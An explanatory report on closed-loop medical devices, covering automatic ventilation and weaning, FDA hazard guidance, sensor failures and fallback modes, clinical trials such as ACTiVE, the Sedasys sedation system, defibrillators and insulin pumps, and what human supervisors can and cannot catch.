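When staff switch on the preparation stage, the ventilator gradually reduces the air it guarantees to 70 per cent of normal, as long as the patient keeps breathing at an acceptable rate. It also lets carbon dioxide rise by up to 5 mmHg, which encourages the patient to breathe. Meanwhile it checks whether the patient is ready for a trial. In an adult, the default conditions include oxygen at or below 40 per cent, end-expiratory pressure at or below 8 cmH₂O, and no more than 35 breaths a minute. The defaults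 also require that the number of breaths per minute, divided by the size of each breath in litres, not exceed 105, because fast, shallow breathing is a sign of struggling. For example, a patient taking 35 breaths a minute of 0.3 litres each scores 117 and fails.

If the patient meets all the conditions for 30 minutes, the ventilator starts a trial. It cuts the guaranteed air to 25 per cent of normal and the end-expiratory pressure to 5 cmH₂O, usually for 30 minutes. The trial stops early if the breathing rate rises by more than half, if the carbon dioxide rises by more than 8 mmHg, or if other limits are broken. Most of these measurements have to be out of range for three minutes before the trial ends, so that a cough does not count as a failure.

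The ventilator then restores its earlier settings, whether the patient passed or failed, and reports the result. Hamilton Medical leaves the decision to remove the breathing tube to the physician, who has to consider things the ventilator cannot measure, such as whether the patient is awake enough to cough. By default, automatic trials start only between 8 am and 8 pm, when more staff are usually on duty.

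### What can go wrong

The FDA divides the hazards of closed-loop devices into those related to the patient, the device and its use. Patient hazards include differences between patients, changes in their illness, and effects of the dose that the controller does not measure. For example, an anaesthetic dosed according to brain activity may lower blood pressure, and a second loop controlling blood pressure would then give more of another drug. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to study how loops affect each other. Evidence on several loops running at once is still scarce. *Fully automated life support*, a pilot study, tested this in healthy pigs and describes its system as the first of its kind.

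A patient's condition can also make a measurement misleading. Exhaled carbon dioxide is normally 2 to 5 mmHg lower than the level in arterial blood, but in diseased lungs the gap can be much wider. Hamilton Medical gives the example of a patient whose exhaled level is 45 mmHg, in the middle of the target range, while a blood test shows 55. If the doctor wants 45 in the blood, staff must lower the target for exhaled carbon dioxide by 10. Without the blood test, the controller would keep giving too little air. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, followed 100 patients on this mode. In two of them, staff turned off the ventilation controller for a day because the gap had widened and the blood had become dangerously acidic.

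In the extreme case, cardiac arrest, blood stops flowing and little carbon dioxide reaches the lungs, so the exhaled level drops however badly the patient needs air. A controller that treated this drop as a sign of too much ventilation would give the patient less air. This is probably why Hamilton Medical tells staff not to use the ventilation controller during a cardiac arrest. The ventilator also treats any exhaled level below 10 mmHg as unreliable.

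Device hazards include inaccurate or noisy sensors, lost connections, delays and cyberattacks. FDA notes that a sensor accurate enough for a display may not be accurate enough to drive a controller. A nurse can ignore a strange number on a monitor, but a controller acts on it unless it is designed to reject such readings.

Use hazards come from the way people work with the device. FDA lists automation bias, declining vigilance and skills, and loss of awareness of the patient's condition. Other use hazards are simpler. For example, staff may select automatic control but forget to confirm it, then believe that the ventilator is adjusting itself. They may also start a new patient with the "last patient" option, which keeps the previous patient's height and sex and therefore the wrong predicted weight.

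### A slipped oxygen probe

Suppose a patient is stable on 40 per cent oxygen with a true saturation of 95 per cent. The finger probe slips and reads 82 per cent, so the controller raises the oxygen. The table shows the percentage of oxygen the patient would receive. Its protections are invented, except for the rate limit, which is the one from the Hamilton ventilator.

| Time after the probe slips | No protection | Rate limit only | Rate limit and 60% ceiling | Signal check and fallback |
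|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| 2½ minutes | 100 | 64 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

A rate limit gives staff about five minutes to find the probe before the oxygen reaches its maximum. But it delays treatment by the same amount if the reading is true, so the Hamilton ventilator skips the rate limit when the saturation looks critically low. A false reading that low therefore puts the patient straight on 100 per cent oxygen. This is a reasonable choice for an adult, since a few minutes of too much oxygen do far less damage than a few minutes of too little.

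A ceiling on the oxygen concentration limits the harm from a falsely low reading even if nobody responds. With the ceiling at 60 per cent, the patient receives more oxygen than necessary but avoids the highest concentrations, which can damage the lungs over many hours. However, a patient whose reading is accurate and who needs 90 per cent would get too little, so a ceiling is safe only if reaching it also triggers an alarm.

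The low-saturation alarm would sound almost immediately and bring a nurse to the bed. But because the screen would show low oxygen, a hurried nurse might turn the oxygen up by hand and repeat the controller's mistake. A poor-signal message would lead the nurse to check the finger sensor first.

Of the protections here, only the signal check deals with the fault itself. A pulse oximeter detects the pulse in the finger, and a loose probe usually gives a weak or irregular one, so the device can reject the reading. The check can miss a loose probe that still gives a clean pulse. Hamilton Medical acknowledges that a saturation reading can be wrong even when the quality indicator is good, and requires staff to use separate monitoring, such as blood tests or a bedside monitor, though a bedside monitor helps only if it has its own probe.

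After a device detects a fault, its fallback mode determines what the patient receives next. The FDA gives the example of a drug controller that loses its sensor, alerts the user, and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. The Hamilton ventilator freezes the oxygen and end-expiratory pressure after 30 seconds without a reliable signal and sounds an alarm. If the carbon dioxide signal fails, the ventilator holds the volume of air per minute at its last value, or raises it to 100 per cent of normal if that value was lower, because too little air is usually the greater danger. Losing the saturation signal also disables the automatic jump to 100 per cent oxygen.

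A frozen setting is safe only for a limited time. FDA advises manufacturers to design fallback modes around the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and to verify that users can do what the fallback requires of them. If a clinician needs five minutes to take over, the fallback must keep the patient safe for at least that long. A patient who has been stable on 40 per cent oxygen all day will probably be safe at that setting for much longer, but one who was getting worse when the signal failed may not be.

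Signals are more likely to fail in sicker patients. In the study by Arnal and colleagues, staff turned off the oxygen and end-expiratory pressure controllers for a day in seven of the 100 patients because the saturation signal was poor. Five of the seven were in shock, a state in which too little blood reaches the fingers for a good reading. The researchers reported no harm, but all these patients were in an intensive care unit with staff nearby.

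In its risk analysis, Hamilton Medical also judges the ventilator's remaining risks acceptable partly because "a qualified health professional is always available to intervene at the bedside". That professional is therefore one of the device's safeguards, and a hospital that leaves the ventilator unwatched at night is using it outside the conditions the company assumed.

A probe that reads too high is more dangerous than the opposite error, shown in the table. If the probe reads 97 per cent while the true saturation is 82, the controller lowers the oxygen, going from 40 to 30 per cent in about six minutes at the Hamilton rate. No saturation alarm sounds, because the reading looks normal. A minimum oxygen setting limits the harm, but a second, independent sensor may be the only way to detect the error.

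### Deterioration hidden by automatic control

A controller can also mislead staff when every part of it works. Suppose a patient develops pneumonia overnight. The controller holds the saturation steady by giving more oxygen, as it does with a collapsed lung. The figures in the table are invented. The last column divides the saturation by the oxygen fraction, which gives a rough measure of how well the lungs are working.

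| Time | Saturation (%) | Oxygen delivered (%) | Saturation ÷ oxygen fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 94 | 35 | 269 |
| 2 am | 94 | 45 | 209 |
| 4 am | 94 | 65 | 145 |
| 6 am | 94 | 90 | 104 |

The lungs have lost more than half of their ability to take up oxygen, but the patient's oxygen saturation, the number staff watch most closely, has not changed. The saturation alarm therefore stays silent.

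Under manual control, the patient's oxygen saturation would have begun to fall soon after midnight. The alarm would have sounded, or a nurse would have turned up the oxygen and noticed that it needed turning up again an hour later. FDA warns that automatic changes can keep a reading steady when it would otherwise have set off an alarm, and that staff no longer learn that a patient is getting worse from having to change the dose themselves.

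By 6 am the controller can raise the oxygen by only 10 more percentage points. If the pneumonia gets worse, the saturation will fall and the alarm will sound, but by then the easiest remedy will be used up and harm may be minutes away. A warning at 2 am would have given the staff hours to order an X-ray, start antibiotics or call a senior doctor.

The same thing can happen with other treatments. A controller that holds blood pressure steady with a drug can hide internal bleeding until the drug no longer works. *Usefulness of INTELLiVENT-ASV for postoperative ventilator-associated pneumonia* describes a case in which the Hamilton ventilator gradually raised the oxygen to 60 per cent as the patient's lungs got worse, and lowered it again as they recovered. The controller worked as designed, and the rising oxygen was the sign of illness.

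The remedy is to monitor the dose as well as the result. The FDA recommends that devices display the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when they are close to their safe limits or have been at maximum for longer than expected. An alarm at the maximum would have come too late for this patient, who was still below it at 6 am, on 90 per cent oxygen. Hamilton ventilators let staff set an alert for any oxygen level from 40 to 100 per cent, or turn it off. An alert set at 60 per cent would have sounded shortly before 4 am.

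A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The Hamilton mode normally starts patients on 60 per cent oxygen, so an alert at 40 per cent would sound for nearly every new patient. An alert for rapid change avoids that problem. One that sounded whenever the oxygen had risen by 10 points in two hours would have alerted the staff at 2 am. It would also sound when a patient temporarily needed extra oxygen after being moved, so staff would need to tell quickly whether a rise was temporary.

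### FDA's advice on design

FDA issued its final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices in September 2023, after a draft in 2021. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the final version added examples of devices and risks that manufacturers had asked for. The guidance's recommendations do not bind manufacturers, and they do not cover how to run clinical studies of these devices.

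The FDA recommends entry criteria, so that automatic control starts only when the device has enough information about the patient. The Hamilton ventilator, for example, doesn't start automatic control of the air volume until the carbon dioxide signal is good enough. Exit criteria are just as important, since a person who takes over needs to know what the device has been doing. The FDA wants the device to report how much it has delivered, the patient's vital sign history, and why it stopped. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. If a nurse gave a large dose of a sedative by hand and the controller has no record of it, the controller may give a second dose.

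Limits on the dose can apply to its size, its rate of change or the total over time. FDA counts towards the total any drug the device has delivered that has not yet taken effect, which guards against overshoot. An anaesthesia machine should also never deliver less than 21 per cent oxygen, the concentration in ordinary air. Like an interlock, a limit works only if the code that failed cannot also disable it.

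Logs let investigators reconstruct an accident. The device should record its measurements, its doses, every change of mode, and every time a clinician stepped in. The Hamilton ventilator stores at least ten days of breath-by-breath data. A log of keystrokes and turntable positions might have shown AECL's engineers the cause of the first Therac-25 accident at Tyler within a day. Logs of clinicians' interventions are also the best evidence of how often people have to correct a controller.

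FDA states that the guidance gives no specific recommendations for controllers that use machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the training and test patients represent those who will use the device. It also suggests that they discuss the design and test plan with the agency before applying. The manufacturer of a ventilator with a learned controller therefore has detailed advice on sensors, limits, alarms and fallback modes, but has to work out with FDA how to show that the learned part is safe.

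## How automated life support performs in patients

Until recently, most trials of automatic (closed-loop) ventilation were too small to show whether it helped patients recover faster or survive more often, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical-care review of the first large randomised trial. In 2024 Goossen and colleagues reviewed these small trials and found that closed-loop ventilators chose settings at least as well as intensive care staff did.

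### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) gives the results for 602 adults on INTELLiVENT-ASV, Hamilton Medical's automatic ventilation mode, and 599 whose staff set the ventilator themselves under a protocol. The protocol called for small breaths and limited pressures, and required staff to check at least three times a day whether the patient could manage with less help. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled the patients between October 2020 and June 2025. Each patient had been on a ventilator for less than an hour, and doctors expected them to need it for at least a day.

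The main measure was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died scored zero. The median was 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 with manual control, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). By day 28, 37.2 per cent of the automatic group and 36.5 per cent of the manual group had died. With groups of this size, the true effect of the automatic mode could be anything from about five fewer deaths per 100 patients to six more.

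Survivors spent a median of 3.3 days on the ventilator in the automatic group and 2.6 in the manual group, so the controller did not shorten ventilation and may have slightly prolonged it. One possible reason is that doctors decided when to remove the breathing tube in both groups, so a patient who was ready overnight probably had to wait for them either way.

Blood oxygen fell to a severely low level in 16.0 per cent of the automatic group and 21.1 per cent of the manual group. Staff used rescue treatments, mainly turning patients face down, in 14.4 and 20.3 per cent respectively. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They needed to correct for this because testing 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level produces, on average, one "significant" difference by chance. Staff also knew which group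 each patient was in, which could have influenced their decisions about turning. Both results justify another trial but do not establish a benefit.

The automatic mode also did better on a score of ventilation quality, which the researchers could calculate for only 13 per cent of patients. The score put 27 per cent of the automatic group and 45 per cent of the manual group in a "critical" zone. The Bottom Line points out that the zone limits are a matter of judgement and that the patients with enough data may not represent the rest.

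The trial left out many of the patients who are hardest to ventilate automatically. It excluded people on ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body), people whose finger-probe readings were unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning, and people with a body mass index above 40, some lung diseases, or nerve and muscle diseases that prolong ventilation. The results therefore apply mainly to patients whose measurements are reliable enough for the controller to use. After randomisation, the researchers also dropped 313 of 1,514 patients, about a fifth of each group, because they could not obtain written consent.

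Clinicians could override the mode's preset targets at any time, though patients in the automatic group spent a median of 96 per cent of their hours in the assigned mode. ACTiVE therefore tested supervised automation in well-staffed units, and even there rare harms could be missed. If the controller had seriously injured none of the 602 patients, the true rate could still be up to about one in 200 by the 3/n rule. A death caused by the controller might also go unnoticed because more than a third of the group died.

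### Oxygen for premature infants

The blood oxygen of very premature infants often drops suddenly, and both these drops and too much oxygen are linked to serious complications. Controllers that adjust the oxygen automatically keep infants in the target range for longer and reduce staff workload. Most of the evidence came from small studies until *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks of gestation. The 32 hospital units, in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, gave half the infants automatic control as well as routine manual adjustment, and the other half manual adjustment alone.

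The main outcome was death or a serious complication of the gut, lungs or eyes. It occurred in 39 per cent of the automatic group and 41 per cent of the manual group (odds ratio 0.90, 97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24). In each group 9 per cent of the infants died. The researchers stopped the study early because recruitment was slow, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

Staff reported four serious incidents involving the software, or about one for every 135 infants on automatic control. None appeared to harm an infant, but all happened in intensive care units where staff were also adjusting the oxygen by hand. Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals can consider the controllers safe for long-term use to reduce workload, and that the algorithms need testing before routine use.

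Earlier studies could not have settled whether infants benefit from automated oxygen control. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* lists 16, and 12 of these were crossover studies, in which each infant has automatic and manual control in turn. Comparing each infant with themselves is an efficient way to measure differences in time spent in the target oxygen range, but it cannot show which method prevents blindness or death, because every infant has had both.

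### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

In the operating theatre, automated controllers usually stay closer to their targets than people do. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* describes a system that delivers three drugs at once, for sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. All three effects were adequate for 87 per cent of the operation under automatic control and 65 per cent under manual control. Adverse events affected 54 patients in the automatic group and all 60 in the manual group. Events that affect every patient in a group are usually minor, so this difference is weak evidence about serious harm.

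The gap was smaller in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial with 120 children at three centres. The bispectral index is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from brain waves. It stayed between 40 and 60, the intended depth of anaesthesia, for 80 per cent of the time with the controller and 74 per cent without it. But the controller adjusts the propofol dose using the same index that the researchers used to judge it. If the index is wrong for a child, the controller still scores well even though the anaesthesia is too deep or too light.

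Automation has brought the largest gains in the control of blood-pressure drugs. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reports that under manual control, infusions of noradrenaline, the most common of these drugs, are outside their target range about half the time, and that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. In the five trials that measured time in the target range, closed-loop control raised it by 34 percentage points and cut the time with low pressure by 18 points.

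The trials did not prove that patients did better under automated control. The estimated effect on major complications ranged from an 85 per cent reduction to more than a threefold increase. Most of the trials lasted only for an operation or for two to four hours afterwards. That is long enough to show that a controller can hold blood pressure steady, but a patient in intensive care may need the drug for days, during which syringes run out, lines block and staff change shifts.

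ACTiVE and the infant trial suggest that keeping patients closer to targets may not improve outcomes where staff already keep them within a tolerable range. The targets may also be poor proxies for what harms patients. But automation that achieved the same outcomes with less work for staff would still be useful if the saved time went to patients who needed it.

### When the software only advises

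*A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin-based decision…* (Patel, Mumby and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the BEACON system in 95 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. The trial ran in three intensive care units, in the UK, France and Austria, between March 2020 and May 2021. The researchers connected BEACON to every patient but showed its advice to staff for only 48. They hoped to lower the driving pressure, which stretches the lungs with each breath.

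The pressure averaged 13.8 cmH₂O with advice and 13.7 without. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the estimated effect of the advice was a fall of 0.3 cmH₂O (confidence interval from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 1.5). Some measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange improved, but the researchers did not correct for testing many outcomes, so these gains are as uncertain as those in ACTiVE. Patients whose staff saw the advice had a median of 37.5 ventilator-free days out of 90, against 49 for the others, but this difference could also be due to chance.

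Staff in the BEACON trial followed about 60 per cent of the software's advice. They changed the breathing rate about 2.3 times a day when they could see the advice and 0.9 times when they could not, whereas a closed-loop ventilator can adjust the rate with every breath. If staff mostly rejected bad advice, an automatic version would have carried out that bad advice. If they rejected good advice, or were too busy to read it, an automatic version might have helped. Finding out would require a trial of the same algorithm in both forms, with staff approving each change in one group and the machine acting by itself in the other. Comparing ACTiVE with the BEACON trial cannot answer the question because they used different software and all the BEACON patients had severely inflamed lungs.

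### Sedasys

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, built Sedasys to sedate patients without an anaesthetist during colonoscopies and stomach examinations. It delivered propofol, a drug that works and wears off quickly but can stop a patient's breathing at a dose slightly higher than the one needed for sedation, so its US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give it.

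The team chose the dose rate, and only the team could increase it. The machine measured oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and it prompted the patient at intervals to squeeze a handset, to check that the patient could still respond. When oxygen or breathing began to fall, it paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate. After a serious oxygen or breathing alarm, it stopped the drug until a person restarted it. When blood pressure fell, it only sounded an alarm, because the cause might be something other than the drug.

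The main trial, in 2007, compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients at eight centres. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), oxygen saturation fell below 90 per cent for more than 15 seconds in 5 per cent of colonoscopy patients on Sedasys and 15 per cent of those on the usual drugs. But 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4 per cent) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0 per cent) on the usual drugs. The machine could stop the drug, but a person had to open a deeply sedated patient's airway if it closed.

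In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted propofol sedation system, with conditions. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported that FDA refused approval and that the company appealed. FDA objected that nobody had tested whether the proposed training would let a nurse rescue a patient who was too deeply sedated. It approved the system in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or mildly ill, on the conditions that an anaesthesia professional was on site and immediately available and that someone had the sole task of monitoring the patient's sedation.

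Ethicon could have had the on-site condition removed by completing two studies. The first would enrol 866 patients and record whether staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the condition in force. The second would enrol 7,430 patients to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that an anaesthetist had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. The 3/n rule uses the same reasoning at a lower confidence level. If the study allows for one rescue, the calculation requires about 6,600 patients.

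FDA lists both studies as terminated, and Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* shows that the alarm study ended after 51 patients. Ethicon withdrew from the business in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch at four hospitals. One of them, Virginia Mason in Seattle, had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and more satisfied patients. A careful count of rescues in those procedures would have answered much of FDA's question.

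Ethicon attributed the decision to its investment priorities and denied that safety played a part. Gapinski (2016) describes several commercial problems. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But anaesthetists could bill separately, while clinics had to pay for Sedasys out of their fixed fee for the procedure, so a clinic could lose money by choosing the cheaper option. Few patients met the strict health criteria, and some managers feared lawsuits. The requirement to have an anaesthetist on site probably removed much of the remaining saving.

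Sedasys also had a Class I recall in May 2015. *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015), from a database run by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), attributes it to disinfectants that the instructions did not allow, which had damaged the control unit's plastic. The recall had little to do with how well the machine sedated patients. Sedasys failed as a product before anyone had established whether a trained nurse and a closed-loop pump could safely replace an anaesthetist.

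### Devices that act with nobody watching

Implanted defibrillators have treated patients unsupervised for decades, and they make mistakes. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one centre for a median of more than four years. One in eight received a shock for a dangerous rhythm, and needless shocks were about a fifth as common. Needless shocks are more common with newer designs that keep the wires out of the heart. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 7.1 per cent of patients had one in the first year, down from 9.8 per cent in an earlier trial of the same type of device. A new software filter may explain part of the fall, but doctors had also become more practised at implanting the device.

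Older implantable defibrillators gave more needless shocks. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a 1996 study in which 18 per cent of patients had one within five years. This usually happens because the device mistakes another fast rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation, for a deadly one. Needless shocks are painful and carry risks, but doctors and patients accept them because a device tuned to avoid them all would also miss some cardiac arrests, which are usually fatal if missed.

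Automated external defibrillators rarely recommend a needless shock. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 decisions made during 285 real cardiac arrests, many of them while rescuers were still compressing the chest. The software recognised 94.9 per cent of the rhythms that needed a shock and correctly advised against a shock for at least 99.3 per cent of the others. In children, *Automated external defibrillator* reports that the software missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly advised one for 3 of 1,515 that did not. These figures cover only the analysis of the heart rhythm, and flat batteries and expired pads cause further failures.

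Most public defibrillators are semi-automatic, so the device analyses the heart rhythm and a bystander presses the shock button. A fully automatic model delivers the shock itself after a warning to stand clear. The bystander can check that nobody is touching the patient but can seldom check the diagnosis, and so takes part without supervising the medical decision. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, 226 of 236 untrained people delivered a shock with one type or the other. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a hospital version that stays attached to patients at risk. Doctors program it for each patient beforehand, much as they do with an implant.

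Automated insulin delivery is a less urgent example. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a pump adjusts the insulin, even while the user and often the whole household are asleep. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* reports that the largest gains in several trials came at night. In *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children*, severe low blood sugar and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, each occurred at a rate of 0.9 per 100 patient-years. Each rate is based on a single event, and the researchers considered both events unrelated to the device.

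Trials with control groups are less reassuring about ketoacidosis. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials with 519 young people and found seven cases with automated delivery and one without. The pooled rate ratio was 2.24 (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found no consistent increase across trials and reports that researchers traced the cases to a failed infusion set (the tube that carries insulin under the skin) or to patients not using the device as instructed, rather than to the algorithm.

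Engineers need that distinction to know what to repair, but it matters less to the patient, who can be harmed by a fault in any part of the device, including the tube. If insulin never reaches the body, the algorithm will order more and still fail to lower the glucose. Hardware faults are common. The study of very young children recorded about one device deficiency per child every three months, mostly in the pump worn on the body. *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* lists 36 adverse events among 435 adults, of which 27 involved sensors, skin reactions, infusion sets or pumps.

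### Conditions for acting without a person

People accept defibrillators and insulin pumps partly because each makes a narrow decision. A defibrillator either shocks or waits, and an insulin pump gives a little more or less of one drug. A ventilator controller, by contrast, has to adjust several settings that affect one another.

Automated devices also need a clear signal to work reliably. In the children's defibrillator figures, the software missed only 2 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm it mainly looks for, but 7 of 12 cases of two less distinct rhythms. A device may be safe to leave unsupervised with typical patients but not with unusual ones, so its average error rate is a poor guide to its safety.

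An automated device's actions should be limited so that one mistake cannot do much damage. A defibrillator's shock is over in milliseconds. Nobody can withdraw insulin once it is in the body, so a pump needs a cap on how much it can deliver. The patient's situation should also be tolerable if the device stops. A patient whose implanted defibrillator fails is in the same position as someone without one. An insulin controller that loses its sensor can return to a preset rate, which is how many patients managed their diabetes before automation.

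The last condition is that a person may have no time to act. This is a reason to automate, whereas the other conditions limit the harm that automation can do. Cardiac arrest leaves no time for a supervisor to arrive. Insulin dosing leaves hours to act, but paying someone to sit beside every person with diabetes at night would be impractical, and an alarm can wake the user or a parent. In most intensive care units, someone is already nearby and could act in time, so this condition does not justify leaving the machine unwatched.

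| Treatment | Narrow decision | Clear signal | No time for a person | Limited action | Tolerable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overnight insulin | Yes | Usually | No, but everyone is asleep | Yes, with a dose cap | Yes, for hours |
| Ventilation | No, several linked settings | Usually, but poor in shock | No for settings; a few minutes if the tube comes off | Partly, through rate limits | Fixed settings, for a time; never stopping |
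| Blood-pressure drugs | Yes for the dose, no for the cause | Yes, if the sensor is level with the heart | Minutes | Partly; the drug wears off quickly | No |
| Dialysis | Partly | Yes for pressure in the tubing, no for how much fluid the patient can lose | No, except for bleeding | Yes, with a limit on fluid removal | Yes, usually for hours |
| ECMO | No | Partly | Minutes, and repairs need hands | No | No |

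Ventilation is the hardest to classify because it involves two jobs. The first, adjusting the oxygen or the size of each breath, comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. ACTiVE supports letting a machine do this without approval of each change, provided that someone watches for the hidden deterioration that automatic control can cause. The second job includes reconnecting a tube, clearing mucus and squeezing a bag. These tasks must be done by hand, and a patient who cannot breathe can survive for only minutes, so a person still has to be nearby.

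Controllers for blood-pressure drugs do well in trials but have no tolerable default if they fail. If the device stops the drug, the pressure may collapse, and if it holds the last dose, that dose may soon be wrong. The pressure reading is also easy to distort. The sensor in an arterial line usually hangs on a pole at the height of the patient's heart. If a nurse raises the bed by 15 cm without moving the sensor, the reading rises by about 11 mmHg while the true pressure stays the same, and the controller cuts a drug that the patient still needs. Someone at the bedside can prevent this in seconds, but a remote supervisor looking at the same false reading cannot.

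Dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, is safer to interrupt than the other treatments in intensive care. The machine can usually stop for hours without serious harm, apart from the loss of any blood that clots in the tubing. Some patients already run it at home overnight. The remaining danger is that a needle slips out, because the pump can then drain much of a patient's blood within minutes, and the pressure in the tubing may barely change. Overnight dialysis therefore needs a separate blood-leak sensor more than a better controller.

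ECMO meets almost none of the conditions. It may do all the work of the lungs and, in some patients, most of the work of the heart. If the pump stops, or air or a clot gets into the circuit, a trained person has to clamp tubes and replace parts by hand. The BEACON trial suspended the software's advice during ECMO because the algorithm could not function. An automatic controller might take over small adjustments to the gas flow, which would save specialists some work, but they would still need to be present.

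### Where no specialist is available

The case for going further with automation is strongest where no specialist is available. In ACTiVE, the controller performed about as well as expert staff who followed a good protocol. The Bottom Line suggests that automation could do better than usual care in hospitals with fewer staff and less expertise. This is plausible because a controller that matches experts should outperform people who rarely ventilate patients. It also fits Price's argument that a tool which always needs a specialist to check it is useless where there are none.

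Requiring a specialist to supervise automatic ventilation can protect patients in hospitals that have one but increase injuries in hospitals that don't. Suppose, in an invented example, that wrong settings injure 8 of every 100 patients when an inexperienced nurse adjusts the ventilator alone, 5 when the ventilator adjusts itself with the same nurse nearby, and 2 when it adjusts itself under a specialist. In a hospital without a specialist, the rule would forbid the automatic mode, and 8 in 100 patients would be injured instead of 5.

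But the ACTiVE result may not carry over to such hospitals. The experts in those seven units also set the controller's targets, took blood tests that showed when its carbon dioxide reading was misleading, treated the illness that put the patient on the ventilator, and could recognise patients for whom the mode was unsuitable. A small hospital may lack the specialist, the blood tests and the spare sensors, and its oxygen supply may be less reliable. The figure there could be 9 in 100 instead of 5, and it would have to be measured to find out.

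Clinics may also treat a stopgap as a reason not to hire anyone. William Landess, who directed anaesthesia services at a hospital group in South Carolina, told Gapinski that some clinics wanted Sedasys in place of an anaesthetist, a use he considered dangerous and its approval did not allow. A regulator could limit this by permitting the unsupervised mode only where a hospital can show it has tried and failed to find staff, although it is hard to define what counts as trying.

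A less risky arrangement combines a machine that adjusts the settings, a local nurse trained to ventilate by hand, and a specialist who covers several hospitals by video. The specialist can set targets and interpret a slow decline, which leaves time for a call, while the nurse deals with a disconnected tube. The nurse also needs written instructions for when the network connection fails.

A trial could compare this arrangement with the care such hospitals now provide. The two studies that FDA required for Sedasys are a reasonable model because they would have counted missed alarms and rescues instead of waiting for deaths. If none of 3,000 patients needed rescue from outside the hospital, the 3/n rule would put the rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Some patients will need outside rescue, though, so the most important outcome is whether help reaches them in time.

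## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Whether a patient gets help in time depends on what the person supervising the machine can do. Supervision involves several tasks, and the same nurse may do one well and another badly. The table lists these tasks for an automatic ventilator.

| Task | What it involves | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Choosing targets and limits, and deciding whether the mode suits the patient | Little, if staff know the patient |
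| Approving | Accepting or rejecting each proposed change | Automation bias, lack of time |
| Watching | Following the readings while nothing is wrong | Fading attention |
| Noticing a fault | Recognising a wrong reading or setting | Alarm fatigue, misleading sensors |
| Taking over | Changing the settings or ventilating by hand | Distance, loss of skill |
| Answering for the result | Explaining what happened and accepting responsibility | Having had little control over it |

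Staff set the controller's goals before it starts and answer for the result afterwards, so they do neither during an emergency. It is also impractical for them to approve each change on a ventilator that can adjust itself with every breath. The patient's safety therefore depends mainly on staff watching the machine, noticing problems and taking over, which people do badly when a machine normally does the work.

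### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks they cannot automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation also removes the practice that these tasks require.

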